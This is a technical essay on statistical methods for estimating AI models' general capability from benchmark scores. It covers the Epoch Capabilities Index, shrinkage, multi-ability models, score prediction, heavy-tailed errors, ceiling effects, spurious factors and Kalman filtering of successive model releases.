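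A model's index also depends on which tests it took. Suppose one developer's models score 10 points above the curve on coding and 10 below it on vision. A model with three coding scores and one vision score would average 5 points above the curve. If the benchmarks' curves are as shallow as WeirdML's, that would add 2.5 points to its index, while one coding score and three vision scores would subtract 2.5. Two successive models from this developer that took the same mix of tests would have the same bias, so comparing them is safer than comparing either with a rival's model.

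Strengths shared by a developer's models also distort the links between benchmarks. If most of the models connecting an old benchmark to a new coding benchmark come from a developer whose models are especially good at coding, the new benchmark will look easier than it is. Capability estimates for other models tested on it would then be too low. Adding more models from the same developer doesn't shrink this error, as it would if a single linking model happened to be unusually good at coding.

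Deciding what counts as one benchmark causes a similar problem. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same. The split would also make the estimate appear more precise. Epoch AI guards against one such case by using only the newer version of FrontierMath when a model has taken both. Analysing individual questions would be a better solution, but few benchmarks have published results for each question.

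### Why a flat prior hardly shrinks the estimate

A flat prior has no group average for the estimate to shrink toward. Its range is also very wide, covering at least several hundred index points if the slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML are typical.

Suppose the coding benchmark in the running case has a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty equal to the average capability of the new model's contemporaries. Its score of 70 puts it 4.0 index points above them. Signal extraction reduces the expected score to 55, which is only 1.0 index point above average. If the model scored 70 on several such benchmarks, with no shared strengths, the two estimates would get closer:

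| Benchmarks | Flat prior | Signal extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With the four scores that Epoch AI requires, the flat prior would still overstate the model's likely lead by about 80%.

Epoch AI has a good reason for using flat priors, however. They assume nothing about how capability depends on release date, developer or computing power, so a trend in the index can't simply be one that the analysts built in. Like a Bartlett score, the index is not shrunk toward a mean, so readers can apply their own shrinkage. An interval as wide as o3's corresponds to a standard error of about 1 index point. If the capabilities of comparable models have a standard deviation of 3 points, the weight *β* is about 0.9 and shrinkage hardly matters. For close rivals with a standard deviation of 1 point, *β* is about 0.5. Shared strengths would reduce both weights,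 because they make the true error larger than the published one.

### Four abilities instead of one

Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. The problem is more obvious when people take the tests too, because a single capability number can't put people ahead of a model on one test and behind it on another. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but many AI models do the opposite.

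A 2026 extension of the index therefore gives every test-taker four abilities and every benchmark four slopes:

expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *S*(slope₁ × ability₁ + … + slope₄ × ability₄ − difficulty)

Here *S* is the same S-shaped curve and *c* is the score from guessing. Because the abilities add up, strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. The test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts.

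The extra flexibility makes the abilities hard to identify uniquely. If we replace two of them with two different mixtures of the pair and adjust the slopes to match, every expected score stays the same. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The runs gave consistent results only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family is likely to improve on the last.

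The four abilities then corresponded roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The best AI models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge, although those tests reward wide recall more than the ability to do research. People ranked higher on the older tests, but no leading AI model had taken the benchmarks that define that ability. Four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on agentic work. Four abilities predict held-out scores much better than one, so the single index clearly leaves out some information. However, the human comparisons depend heavily on the added assumptions.

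### Filling in the missing scores

If a few numbers describe a model well, they should predict its scores on benchmarks it hasn't taken. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested this on 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores, or 23% of the possible total. Their method, BenchPress, converts each percentage to the logarithm of its odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), and standardises each benchmark. It then predicts

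standardised score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

The model has two values, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and the benchmark has two, *v*₁ and *v*₂. The software holds the benchmark values fixed while it finds the best model values, then does the reverse, and repeats until all the values settle. It then converts the predictions back to percentages.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two dimensions because, in a related method without the offsets, predictions of hidden scores were best with two and got worse with more. Two dimensions also accounted for more than 90% of the variance in every complete block of scores they examined. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the block with the most benchmarks, 13, had only six models, and six models can differ in at most five independent ways.

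The first dimension tracks general capability. 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with it, even without the filled-in scores. The second dimension separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. It doesn't follow overall strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above GPT-5.5 on it.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, half the predictions were within 4.6 points. If the errors in Ho and colleagues' fit were Gaussian, half of them would be within about 6.7 points. The extra dimension may explain part of the improvement, but the two studies used different data. There is little room for further improvement, because a change in test software alone can shift a score by more than 5 points.

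BenchPress looks even more accurate in a test on 27 newly released models, but much of that is due to how the test counts errors. When BenchPress had five known scores per model and learned only from older models, its median error was 4.8 points. With ten known scores, the median error fell to 2.6. But the test counts each known score as a prediction with zero error. A typical model in the data has 31 scores, so if ten are known, the median of all 31 errors is only the sixth smallest of the 21 errors on scores BenchPress had to predict. The drop from 4.8 to 2.6 is therefore a poor measure of how accurate a typical prediction is.

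*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) reported less encouraging results from an independent test on a smaller BenchPress dataset of 83 models and 49 benchmarks. Given a new model's scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks, a standard method called kernel ridge predicted the rest hardly better than the benchmark averages did. A neural network's squared error was about 40% lower than kernel ridge's. The test didn't include Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own method, so it doesn't contradict their result, but it shows that a reasonable method can predict poorly when the table is sparse.

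BenchPress can also predict scores well without estimating *g* well. One coding score helps it predict another partly because both depend on coding skill. Such predictions may be enough for deciding whether to pay for another benchmark run, but they are not enough for judging how a model would do at work nobody has tested.

### What one index point means

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. A single value means nothing by itself. Critics reply that the scores rank the models much more reliably than they measure the distances between them, because the distances depend on the assumed curve.

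If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 60% on the S-shaped curve takes 4.1 index points, and going from 90% to 95% takes 7.5. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the second gain would take half as many index points as the first. When Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, the straight line explained 86.8% of the variance and the S-shaped curve 86.4%, so their data give no reason to prefer either.

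Overlapping benchmarks partly constrain the capability scale, because a single scale has to fit them all. For example, a gain from 90% to 95% on an easy test may correspond to a gain from 30% to 50% on a harder one. But this constraint holds only if the curves relating capability to expected score have the same shape on every benchmark, apart from difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, we could stretch one part of the capability scale, bend the curves to match, and get the same expected scores.

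Epoch AI concedes that other things people care about need not be linear in the index. Its example is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. A gain of 10 points would therefore take one model from one-minute tasks to four-minute tasks and another from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks. Measured in minutes, the second gain is 60 times as large as the first.

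In the formula, each additional index point multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor at every level, where the odds are the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%. For ARC-AGI the factor is about 1.23. The scores provide no evidence that equal factors represent equal amounts of general capability. The index is reliable for judging which of two models is probably stronger, and for estimating rough gaps between models that took similar tests, but a claim that one advance was twice as large as another depends on the choice of curve.

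## Scores with ceilings, outliers and other non-Gaussian features

In the running example, a weight of 0.25 gives the best linear rule, but a nonlinear rule may do better if the components are not Gaussian.

Measurement error is usually close to Gaussian, because a benchmark score averages many answers, and averages of many independent bounded quantities are approximately Gaussian. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes rules for ending an evaluation early, uses a Beta distribution for scores on a single test item but a Gaussian for averages over groups of items. The Gaussian makes the calculation about 20 times faster. Averaging doesn't make task-specific skill Gaussian, because each model has one lasting level of skill on a benchmark, and a few models may have far more than the rest.

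### Why a huge gain can be weaker evidence than a modest one

Suppose *g* is Gaussian with a variance of 1. Nine in ten models are ordinary, and their task-specific skill also has a variance of 1. The rest are specialists, whose task-specific skill has a variance of 25, perhaps because some developers concentrate on this kind of work. This example omits measurement error to keep the arithmetic short. If one unit is 5 points, *g* varies as much as in the running case.

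Across all models, skill has a variance of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, and scores have a variance of 4.4. The best linear estimate of *g* is therefore the surprise multiplied by 1/4.4, or about 0.23.

The best estimate of any kind is the conditional mean, the average *g* of models with that score. For a model known to be ordinary, it would be half the surprise. For a known specialist, it would be a twenty-sixth. The observer doesn't know which kind of model it is, so the two have to be averaged:

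estimate = P(ordinary) × surprise/2 + P(specialist) × surprise/26

The probabilities depend on the surprise as well:

odds of ordinary to specialist = 9 × √13 × exp(−3 × surprise²/13)

There are nine ordinary models for every specialist. The other two terms compare how often each kind of model gets such a score. Scores have a variance of 2 among ordinary models and 26 among specialists, so ordinary models are relatively common near the average and very rare far from it.

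| Surprise | Chance the model is ordinary | Best estimate of *g* | Best linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 93% | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.40 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 0.8% | 0.25 | 1.36 |

At 5 points per unit, a 10-point lead suggests a general advantage of 4.7 points, but a 30-point lead suggests one of only 1.3. The 30-point lead is 6 units above expectation, which is more than four standard deviations for an ordinary model but little more than one for a specialist. A model with that lead is therefore almost certainly a specialist, and its score is weak evidence about *g*.

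The few specialists raise the total variance, so the linear rule gives modest gains about half the credit they deserve. It also gives a surprise of 6 more than five times as much credit as it should. The rule's average squared error is 0.77, compared with 0.60 for the best estimate and 1 for assuming that every model is average.

### When general capability makes the jumps

If the two distributions are swapped, task-specific skill always has a variance of 1, while *g* has a variance of 1 for 90% of models and 25 for the other 10%. A new training method that occasionally improves a model at everything would produce this pattern. The best estimate of *g* is then 1.07 for a surprise of 2 and 5.75 for a surprise of 6, so a huge gain should be credited almost entirely to general progress.

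Scores on this benchmark have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so an observer could not use this benchmark alone to tell which case applies, however much data they had.

If *g* and skill each have a 10% chance of jumping, the best estimate of *g* after a surprise of 6 is 3. This estimate is misleading because there is only about a 5% chance that *g* is between 2 and 4. Most likely, either *g* jumped and is near 5.8, or skill jumped and *g* is near 0.2. An observer should report both possibilities instead of a single number with a margin of error.

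A second benchmark usually shows whether a gain is isolated or general. Suppose it works the same way, with task-specific skill unrelated to skill on the first. If the model's surprise on the second benchmark is 1, the estimate of *g* drops from 3 to 0.74. If it is 5, the estimate rises to 5.26. The best linear rule adds the two surprises and divides by three. It gives 2.33 and 3.67, so it hardly distinguishes the two cases.

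The second benchmark has to test a different kind of work, because a coding specialist would be far ahead on any two coding benchmarks. The observer also has reason to think that *g* is the component that jumps if earlier models with a huge lead on one benchmark usually led by a similar margin on unrelated ones.

### Outliers and heavy tails

Statisticians treat this as a problem of conflicting information. *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (Gagnon, Desgagné and Bédard, 2016) explains that when an analysis assumes Gaussian errors and some observations disagree with the rest, the estimate falls between the two groups and the estimated error becomes large enough to cover both. The linear estimate of 2.33 above is a compromise of this kind, because a *g* of 2.33 explains neither score well.

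The usual remedy is an error distribution with heavy tails, which makes extreme values more probable than a Gaussian does. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that, under suitable conditions, an analysis with heavy tails ends up rejecting one of its sources of information as the conflict between them grows. The analysis discounts the extreme score if task-specific skill has the heavier tail, and the prior expectation that the model is close to average if *g* does.

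Rejection is never complete in the specialist example, because each of its two groups is Gaussian. The estimate slowly rises again once the surprise exceeds about 6.

A common choice is the Student-t distribution, which looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails. Smaller values of its degrees of freedom, *ν*, make the tails heavier. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) shows that this model is only partly robust. As an outlier moves away, its exact value stops mattering, but it still contributes a factor of *σ* to the power *ν* to the likelihood, where *σ* is the scale of the errors. Each ordinary observation contributes a factor of 1/*σ*, so with four degrees of freedom one outlier cancels the factors from four ordinary observations. A few specialists could therefore make a benchmark look noisier than it is for everyone else, and the analysis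 would give too little weight to all the scores on it.

Gagnon and colleagues avoid this with a "super heavy-tailed" distribution, which resembles a Gaussian except in the tails. They prove that an outlier's influence then gradually vanishes. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) extends such results to a broad class of error distributions, provided the priors on the regression coefficients and the error scale are well behaved.

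These proofs concern regression, where the analyst observes the explanatory variables. In a factor model, *g* is unobserved, so the results don't automatically apply. O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the theory they review falls far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use.

Robust methods also rest on an assumption about AI. An observer who gives heavy tails to task-specific skill but not to *g* assumes in advance that a very large gain on one benchmark is probably specific to that benchmark. This is reasonable if developers often specialise or train on the test, but it would lead the observer to dismiss the first sign of a real general advance until other benchmarks confirmed it.

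### Floors and ceilings

Percentage scores also compress differences in capability near the ceiling. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, two models 10 index points apart could score 26% and 74%, a gap of 48 percentage points. If the weaker model scored 95% instead, the same difference in capability would put the stronger one at 99.4%, a gap of only 4.4 points.

The noise also shrinks near the limits, though more slowly. Dividing the noise in Epoch AI's Beta model by the steepness of the curve gives the uncertainty in index points:

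uncertainty = 2*σ* / (slope × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))

As before, *p* is the expected score and *σ* is the noise at 50%. The table again uses ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and a *σ* of 0.10, the centre of Epoch AI's prior.

| Expected score | Noise (percentage points) | Uncertainty (index points) | Uncertainty if noise stayed at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | ±1.9 | ±1.9 |
| 80% | 8.0 | ±2.4 | ±3.0 |
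| 90% | 6.0 | ±3.2 | ±5.3 |
| 95% | 4.4 | ±4.4 | ±10.0 |
| 99% | 2.0 | ±9.6 | ±48 |

A score near 95% therefore deserves about 1/5 of the weight of a score near 50%, but an analyst who assumed constant noise would give it only about 1/28.

Even ±4.4 is too simple, because the uncertainty is larger on the upper side. A score one standard deviation below 95% converts to an index 3.2 points lower, but a score one standard deviation above converts to an index 10 points higher, so a model close to the ceiling could be much more capable than its score indicates.

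A benchmark's ceiling can be below 100%. If 5% of its questions have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores about 95%. A model that scores 94% would then seem to be 13 index points above the benchmark's difficulty if the ceiling were assumed to be 100%, but the right figure is about 22.

Guessing similarly raises the floor. Kearns notes that an ordinary S-shaped curve wrongly predicts scores near zero for the smallest models on multiple-choice tests, and adds a parameter for guessing. With four options, the floor is 25%. Rescaling the scores so that guessing counts as zero corrects the curve but does not remove the noise. A model that guesses every answer still scores higher on some runs than others, and after rescaling, its sampling error is about 90% as large as that of a model halfway up the scale. The Beta formula would put the noise close to zero there, so it treats some scores near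 the floor as more precise than they are.

### Factors that reflect difficulty

Factor analysis and principal components assume that scores rise linearly with *g*. When benchmarks have floors and ceilings, this assumption can produce factors that don't correspond to any ability.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.21, and neither has any noise or task-specific skill.

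| Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 145 | 96% | 4% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 50% |

Capability determines both columns completely, yet their correlation is only 0.62. The easy benchmark separates the weakest model from the other two, and the hard one separates the strongest.

The effect is larger for individual questions. Suppose 90% of models answer each of two questions correctly, 10% answer each of two others correctly, and all four questions depend perfectly on one ability. The correlation is 1 within each pair but only 0.11 between questions from different pairs. In a principal component analysis, a second component would account for 44% of the variance, even though all four questions measure the same ability.

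*The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests* derived the general result that analysing many-question tests of unequal difficulty tends to introduce a spurious factor, which depends mainly on the differences in difficulty. *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?* recounts a likely example from 1941, when the psychologist J. P. Guilford analysed ten sub-tests of the ability to tell two pitches apart. The sub-tests all used the same task, with larger or smaller differences in pitch, but Guilford found three factors. Loadings on the largest factor fell steadily as the sub-tests got harder. Guilford had no explanation for the factors and accepted that they were distinct abilities.

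For right-or-wrong questions, the standard remedy is the tetrachoric correlation, according to *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items*. It treats each answer as showing whether an underlying Gaussian variable crossed a threshold, and estimates the correlation between these variables. In the four-question example, it would be 1 for every pair. This method adds another Gaussian assumption, about variables that are not observed.

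Converting scores to logits (the logarithm of the odds) straightens the S-shaped curve, so a dimension that arose only from compressed percentages should disappear. The second dimension that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found seems to pass this partial check, because two dimensions predicted hidden scores best on both the raw and the logit scale. It also follows types of work instead of overall strength, so it is probably more than a difficulty factor. Difficulty could still contribute, because one end of the dimension includes 2026 mathematics contests and the other includes older coding tests.

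Rescaling can also create a second large factor, as it seems to have done in Kearns's analysis. Anyone who finds a second factor should therefore check whether it still appears when the scores are scaled differently before naming it.

### Choosing a transform or a likelihood

A transform changes the scores before the analysis. A likelihood leaves them alone and specifies how probable each score is, given a model's capability.

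| Method | What it assumes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit transform | An S-shaped curve, with equal noise on the new scale | Scores of exactly 0% or 100%, which become infinite |
| Binomial likelihood | Independent questions with equal chances of success | Task-specific skill, unless the analyst adds a term for it |
| Beta likelihood | Noise that shrinks near 0% and 100% by a set formula | Scores of exactly 0% or 100% |
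| Student-t errors | Occasional extreme errors that have nothing to do with *g* | Some evidence of real general jumps |
| Mixture | Distinct groups, such as ordinary models and specialists | Precision, unless there are enough specialists to estimate their spread |
| Ranks | Only the order of the models matters | The size of every gap |

Logit transforms correct for ceilings but not for outliers, and can even create outliers by stretching differences between scores close to 100%. Student-t errors and mixtures account for outliers but don't correct for ceilings. Analysts can address both problems by combining remedies, for example by using Student-t errors around an S-shaped curve.

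Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared seven ways of transforming scores before predicting hidden ones. With the method they adopted, the median error was 7.77% of the true score for logits, 7.80% for probits (which use the Gaussian curve instead of the logistic one), 8.00% for ranks and 8.25% for raw percentages. A plain logarithm, which stretches low scores and squeezes high ones, was worst at 9.68%. When they used regressions on similar models instead, logits and raw scores had nearly equal errors of 7.75% and 7.83%, but those regressions gave no prediction for more than a quarter of the hidden scores.

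The logit's advantage is real but small, though the test probably understates how much the choice matters for extreme scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used medians because a few large misses and some near-zero scores would have dominated an average. Medians are a sensible summary of typical accuracy, but they barely reflect the outliers that robust methods are designed to handle. The large misses don't prove that skill is heavy-tailed, since differences in test set-up could also cause them.

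*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also used logits to predict held-out scores on agentic benchmarks. Its best method had a median error of 6.3 percentage points, 46% below the baseline. The improvement shows that the benchmarks overlap, but it doesn't show that logits are better than raw scores, because that method and the two it combines all work on the logit scale.

**Likelihoods for bounded scores.** A binomial likelihood can handle perfect scores, but with 500 questions it implies a standard error of only 2.2 points for a score near 50%. If the true scatter is 10 points, mostly from task-specific skill, the analysis gives each score 20 times the weight it should have.

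Analysing each question separately avoids assuming that all questions are equally difficult, but the statistical models this requires can be hard to fit. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fitted them to the answers of 2,211 language models on six benchmarks. An established program, mirt, failed to reach a solution on four of the six. Questions that nearly every language model gets right or nearly every one gets wrong are one known cause of such failures, so floors and ceilings are a problem here too. Their own algorithm worked on all six benchmarks and ran at least 41 times as fast as the fastest alternative.

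A Beta likelihood needs a correction for perfect scores, which Epoch AI records as 99.9%. The exact value is arbitrary, but it affects the Beta model much less than it would affect a simple logit conversion. On the benchmark in the table of uncertainties, the logit conversion would put a model with a perfect score 33 index points above the benchmark's difficulty, or 44 if the score were recorded as 99.99%. Under the Beta model, if the perfect score were the only evidence, the best-fitting capability would be 21 points above the difficulty with 99.9% and 23 with 99.99%.

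Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, avoid the correction by using a Gaussian distribution whose variance shrinks near 0 and 1 in the same way. This distribution gives impossible scores only a little probability, because its variance is small near the limits. They tested the method on 21 models with nine combinations of task and scoring method, choosing questions one at a time to suit each model. With about 2% of the questions, it put roughly 87% of model pairs in the same order as the full test, compared with about 81% for randomly chosen questions.

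Some of the real scores fitted the assumed variance much better than others, but this made little difference to the rankings. The scoring method that ranked models most accurately had one of the worst fits. The likelihood therefore matters less when the goal is only to rank models on one benchmark. The experiment did not test estimates of *g* or of the gap between two models, and the table of uncertainties shows that these depend strongly on the noise assumption near a ceiling.

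**Guarantees.** *Certifiable Evaluation* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues) derives prediction intervals for a model's scores on tasks it hasn't taken. It assumes sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian distribution. Scores between 0% and 100% always meet this condition if that Gaussian is wide enough, but the intervals widen in proportion to its width. In a test on 157 models and 86 tasks, the proportion of scores inside the 95% intervals was within 0.8 percentage points of 95%. That is good average coverage, but the misses could still have fallen mostly on specialist models, whose scores are the hardest to interpret.

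## Capability that changes over time

The estimates so far treat each model's *g* as fixed. But developers keep releasing models, and an observer who follows one developer wants to update the estimate with every new score. Earlier scores still help, but less as they age.

### Muth's permanent and transitory parts

The economist John Muth solved this problem for household income in 1960. Milton Friedman had argued that people decide how much to spend based on their permanent income rather than this year's income. He estimated permanent income with an average of past incomes that weighted each year a fixed fraction less than the year after it. Muth asked when that average is the best possible estimate.

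Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, sets out Muth's answer. Muth models the logarithm of income as the sum of a constant, a permanent part and a transitory part. The permanent part follows a random walk, so it moves by a random step each period and each step has a lasting effect. The transitory part lasts for only one period. Under these assumptions, Friedman's average is the best estimate of the permanent part. It is also the best forecast of income in every future period, because nobody can foresee the later steps. Lang adds that the statistician Herman Wold had derived a more general version of the result in 1938.

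For a developer's successive models on one benchmark, the same set-up is

score = capability + unique part

capability = previous model's capability + step

Capability here is *g* measured on the benchmark's own scale, and the unique part has a variance of 75 in the running case.

### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman also published in 1960, computes this estimate one score at a time.

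1. Predict. The best guess for the new model's capability is the estimate for the previous one. Its error variance grows by the variance of one step.
2. Compare. The surprise is the new score minus the prediction.
3. Correct. The new estimate is the prediction plus the gain times the surprise.

The gain is a number between 0 and 1:

gain = prediction's error variance / (prediction's error variance + unique variance)

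The gain has the same formula as the shrinkage weight *β*, but with the uncertainty of the prediction in place of the spread among contemporaries. The correction multiplies the error variance by (1 − gain).

Suppose each step has a variance of 18.75, a quarter of the unique variance. The developer's previous model scored 50, the average of its contemporaries, so the estimate is 50 with an error variance of 18.75, as in the original shrinkage calculation. The next step raises the error variance to 37.5. The gain is 37.5/112.5, or one third, so the new model's score of 70 raises the estimate from 50 to 56.7. The table continues with two invented later scores.

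| Release | Score | Prediction | Surprise | Gain | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 50 |
| New model | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0.33 | 56.7 |
| Third model | 60 | 56.7 | 3.3 | 0.37 | 57.9 |
| Fourth model | 70 | 57.9 | 12.1 | 0.38 | 62.5 |

The second score of 70 raises the estimate well above the first estimate, because by then the observer has more evidence that the developer's models have improved.

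The gain soon settles at a steady value. To find it, measure all variances in units of the unique variance. Let *q* be the variance of a step and *p* the prediction's error variance. The gain is *p*/(*p* + 1), and the error variance after the correction happens to be the same number. In the steady state, adding the next step brings it back to *p*:

*p* = *p*/(*p* + 1) + *q*, so *p* = (*q* + √(*q*² + 4*q*))/2

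With *q* = 0.25, *p* is 0.64 and the gain is 0.39. The estimate is then Friedman's average, which gives the latest score a weight of 0.39 and the three before it weights of 0.24, 0.15 and 0.09. The gain would be 0.62 if the steps had the same variance as the unique part, and about 0.10 if they had a hundredth of that variance.

The filter's steady-state error is typically 5.4 points, compared with 4.3 for one score interpreted against a known group of contemporary models. The filter does worse because, after the first release, it uses only this developer's scores. An observer who has results from comparable models should use them too.

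The observer also needs to estimate *q*, and Lang's derivation, which uses the changes between successive scores, suggests how. A lucky score makes one change too large and the next too small, so neighbouring changes have a negative correlation of −1/(2 + *q*). The correlation is −0.44 in the example, −0.50 if capability never changes, and close to zero if real changes in capability are much larger than the noise. With 20 releases, the measured correlation would typically be off by about 0.2, so a single developer's record gives only a rough estimate of *q*.

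### A trend the filter leaves out

Muth's steps are as likely to go down as up, but AI capability has mostly gone up. Suppose it also rises by a steady amount *d* with each release, and the filter ignores this. Every release adds *d* to the estimate's shortfall, and every correction removes 39% of the total. The shortfall stops growing when

shortfall = 0.61 × (shortfall + *d*)

which gives about 1.6*d*. If capability rises by 5 points per release, the estimate stays about 8 points too low, however many scores the observer collects. In effect it is 1.6 releases out of date.

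The Epoch Capabilities Index gives OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 Sol values of 150.0, 149.6, 153.3, 156.5, 158.7 and 161.1, an average rise of 2.2 points per release (Epoch AI data, accessed 1 September 2026). A filter that starts at 150 with a gain of 0.39 and no trend ends at 157.6, which is 3.5 points below the last value. The gain should be higher for index values than for a single score, because they combine many benchmarks and so contain less noise, but any gain below 1 leaves some lag.

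A run of positive surprises shows that the filter is missing a trend. With *d* at 5, scores exceed the predictions by almost 13 points on average, whereas with a correct filter the surprises average zero. A drift term corrects this by adding the expected rise to each prediction. If the rate is unknown, the observer can estimate it along with the level. *Exponential smoothing*, a review of these forecasting methods, credits Charles Holt with developing such a method for trends in the 1950s, with support from the US Office of Naval Research. Releases come at irregular intervals, so both the drift and the step variance should depend on the time since the last release. If progress stalls, however, a filter with a drift term keeps predicting improvement until several scores below its predictions have lowered its estimate of the trend.

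### Strengths that carry over between models

In Muth's model, transitory income is independent from one period to the next. Measurement error roughly meets that condition, but task-specific skill doesn't. A developer that collects good coding data for one model will probably use it for the next, and may keep the same engineers and priorities. Claude and Gemini models have opposite strengths in Ho and colleagues' data, which is weak evidence that task-specific skill persists from one model to the next.

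In the extreme case, a developer's task-specific skill on a benchmark never changes. The filter can't distinguish a permanent advantage in coding, for example, from general capability, so the advantage gradually becomes part of the capability estimate. In the running example, the filter would report a typical error of 5.4 points, but the actual typical error would be 8.8 points, mostly because of task-specific skill, which has a standard deviation of 8 points. More releases from the same developer would not reduce this error.

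Lasting strengths make gains easier to interpret, however, because they cancel out when we subtract one model's score from the next. If the developer's two models have exactly the same task-specific skill, only a change in *g* and two measurement errors can account for the rise from 50 to 70. The errors have a combined variance of 22, so the gain alone implies that *g* rose by

20 × 18.75/(18.75 + 22) = 9.2 points

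If task-specific skill were unrelated in the two models, the same gain would imply a rise of only about 2 points. Real pairs of models presumably fall somewhere in between, and if a developer deliberately worked to improve coding in the newer model, the assumption that skill stayed the same would no longer hold.

The filter can track *g* and task-specific skill separately, each with its own steps, if the observer also has the same models' scores on other kinds of work.

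### How trends create factors

Trends also affect the factor analyses that are supposed to separate *g* from everything else. Alexei Onatski and Chen Wang showed in *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021) how badly this can go wrong. They considered a large number of random walks observed over a long time, with no factor connecting them. Principal component analysis nevertheless finds a few dominant components. In the limit, component *k* accounts for a share of the total variance equal to

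6/(*π*²*k*²)

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%, for a total of 83%. Standard criteria for choosing the number of factors also indicate that factors are present.

This happens because most of a random walk's variance comes from slow movement. Over any fixed period, many walks end up well above or well below where they started, so any two are likely to be strongly correlated, positively or negatively. The first component is a smooth curve that goes from one extreme to the other over the period, and most walks resemble it or its mirror image. Standardising each series first, as benchmark analysts do, lowers the first component's share but leaves the same pattern.

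Steady upward trends can explain why AI benchmarks nearly all correlate positively. Independent random walks can't, because they would give about as many negative correlations as positive ones. In Krakauer's data, a straight line through release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. The lowest figure is for the school mathematics test GSM8K and the highest is for the science test GPQA Diamond. If five benchmarks each got 60% of their variance from such a line and had nothing else in common, every pair would correlate at 0.60, and the first principal component would account for 68% of the variance.

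Parallel analysis cannot rule out a shared trend as the cause of a large first component, because the random tables it uses for comparison have no trend. Benchmarks that share only a trend therefore pass the test easily. In a sample covering several years, a large first component shows that scores rose together, which is already clear from the leaderboard.

Removing the trend gives a better test of whether the benchmarks share anything else. Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's straight-line trend from its scores, using five benchmarks and 19 models. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71. With four benchmarks and 22 models, the share fell from 93% to 81%. Much of the shared variation therefore occurs among models of similar age, which is consistent with Zhu's results after adjusting for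 release date.

But the date line also reflects real progress. In the earlier example of three model generations, removing the line would discard nearly all of the 200 squared points of variance in *g* between generations and leave only the 25 between models of the same generation.

Onatski and Wang recommend analyzing both levels and changes, then comparing the results. For AI, this means checking whether the releases that improved most at coding also improved most at vision. Unrelated random walks have unrelated changes, and so do benchmarks that each rise at their own steady rate. The test requires a lot of data because taking differences doubles the variance of measurement error. In the running example, changes on two benchmarks would correlate at 0.46 if task-specific skill stayed the same between releases, but at only 0.11 if task-specific skill in one release were unrelated to that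 in the next. A weak correlation between changes is therefore poor evidence against a shared factor.

### Krakauer's factor across model generations

A benchmark's loading can also change, for example when scores approach the ceiling. On an S-shaped curve, the loading falls by about four fifths as scores rise from 50% to 95%, even though the questions still test the same thing. Krakauer's fitted curves for record scores level off at 94% for the knowledge test MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, but each curve is based on only seven or eight data points.

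A loading may also change because new models solve the tasks differently. Krakauer looked for such changes in 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, with scores on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so the study compared periods using four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, the harder mathematics test MATH and the programming test HumanEval. The second component's share in this table is calculated from the study's eigenvalues.

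| Models released | Number of models | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 21% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 6% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 10% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% | 35% |

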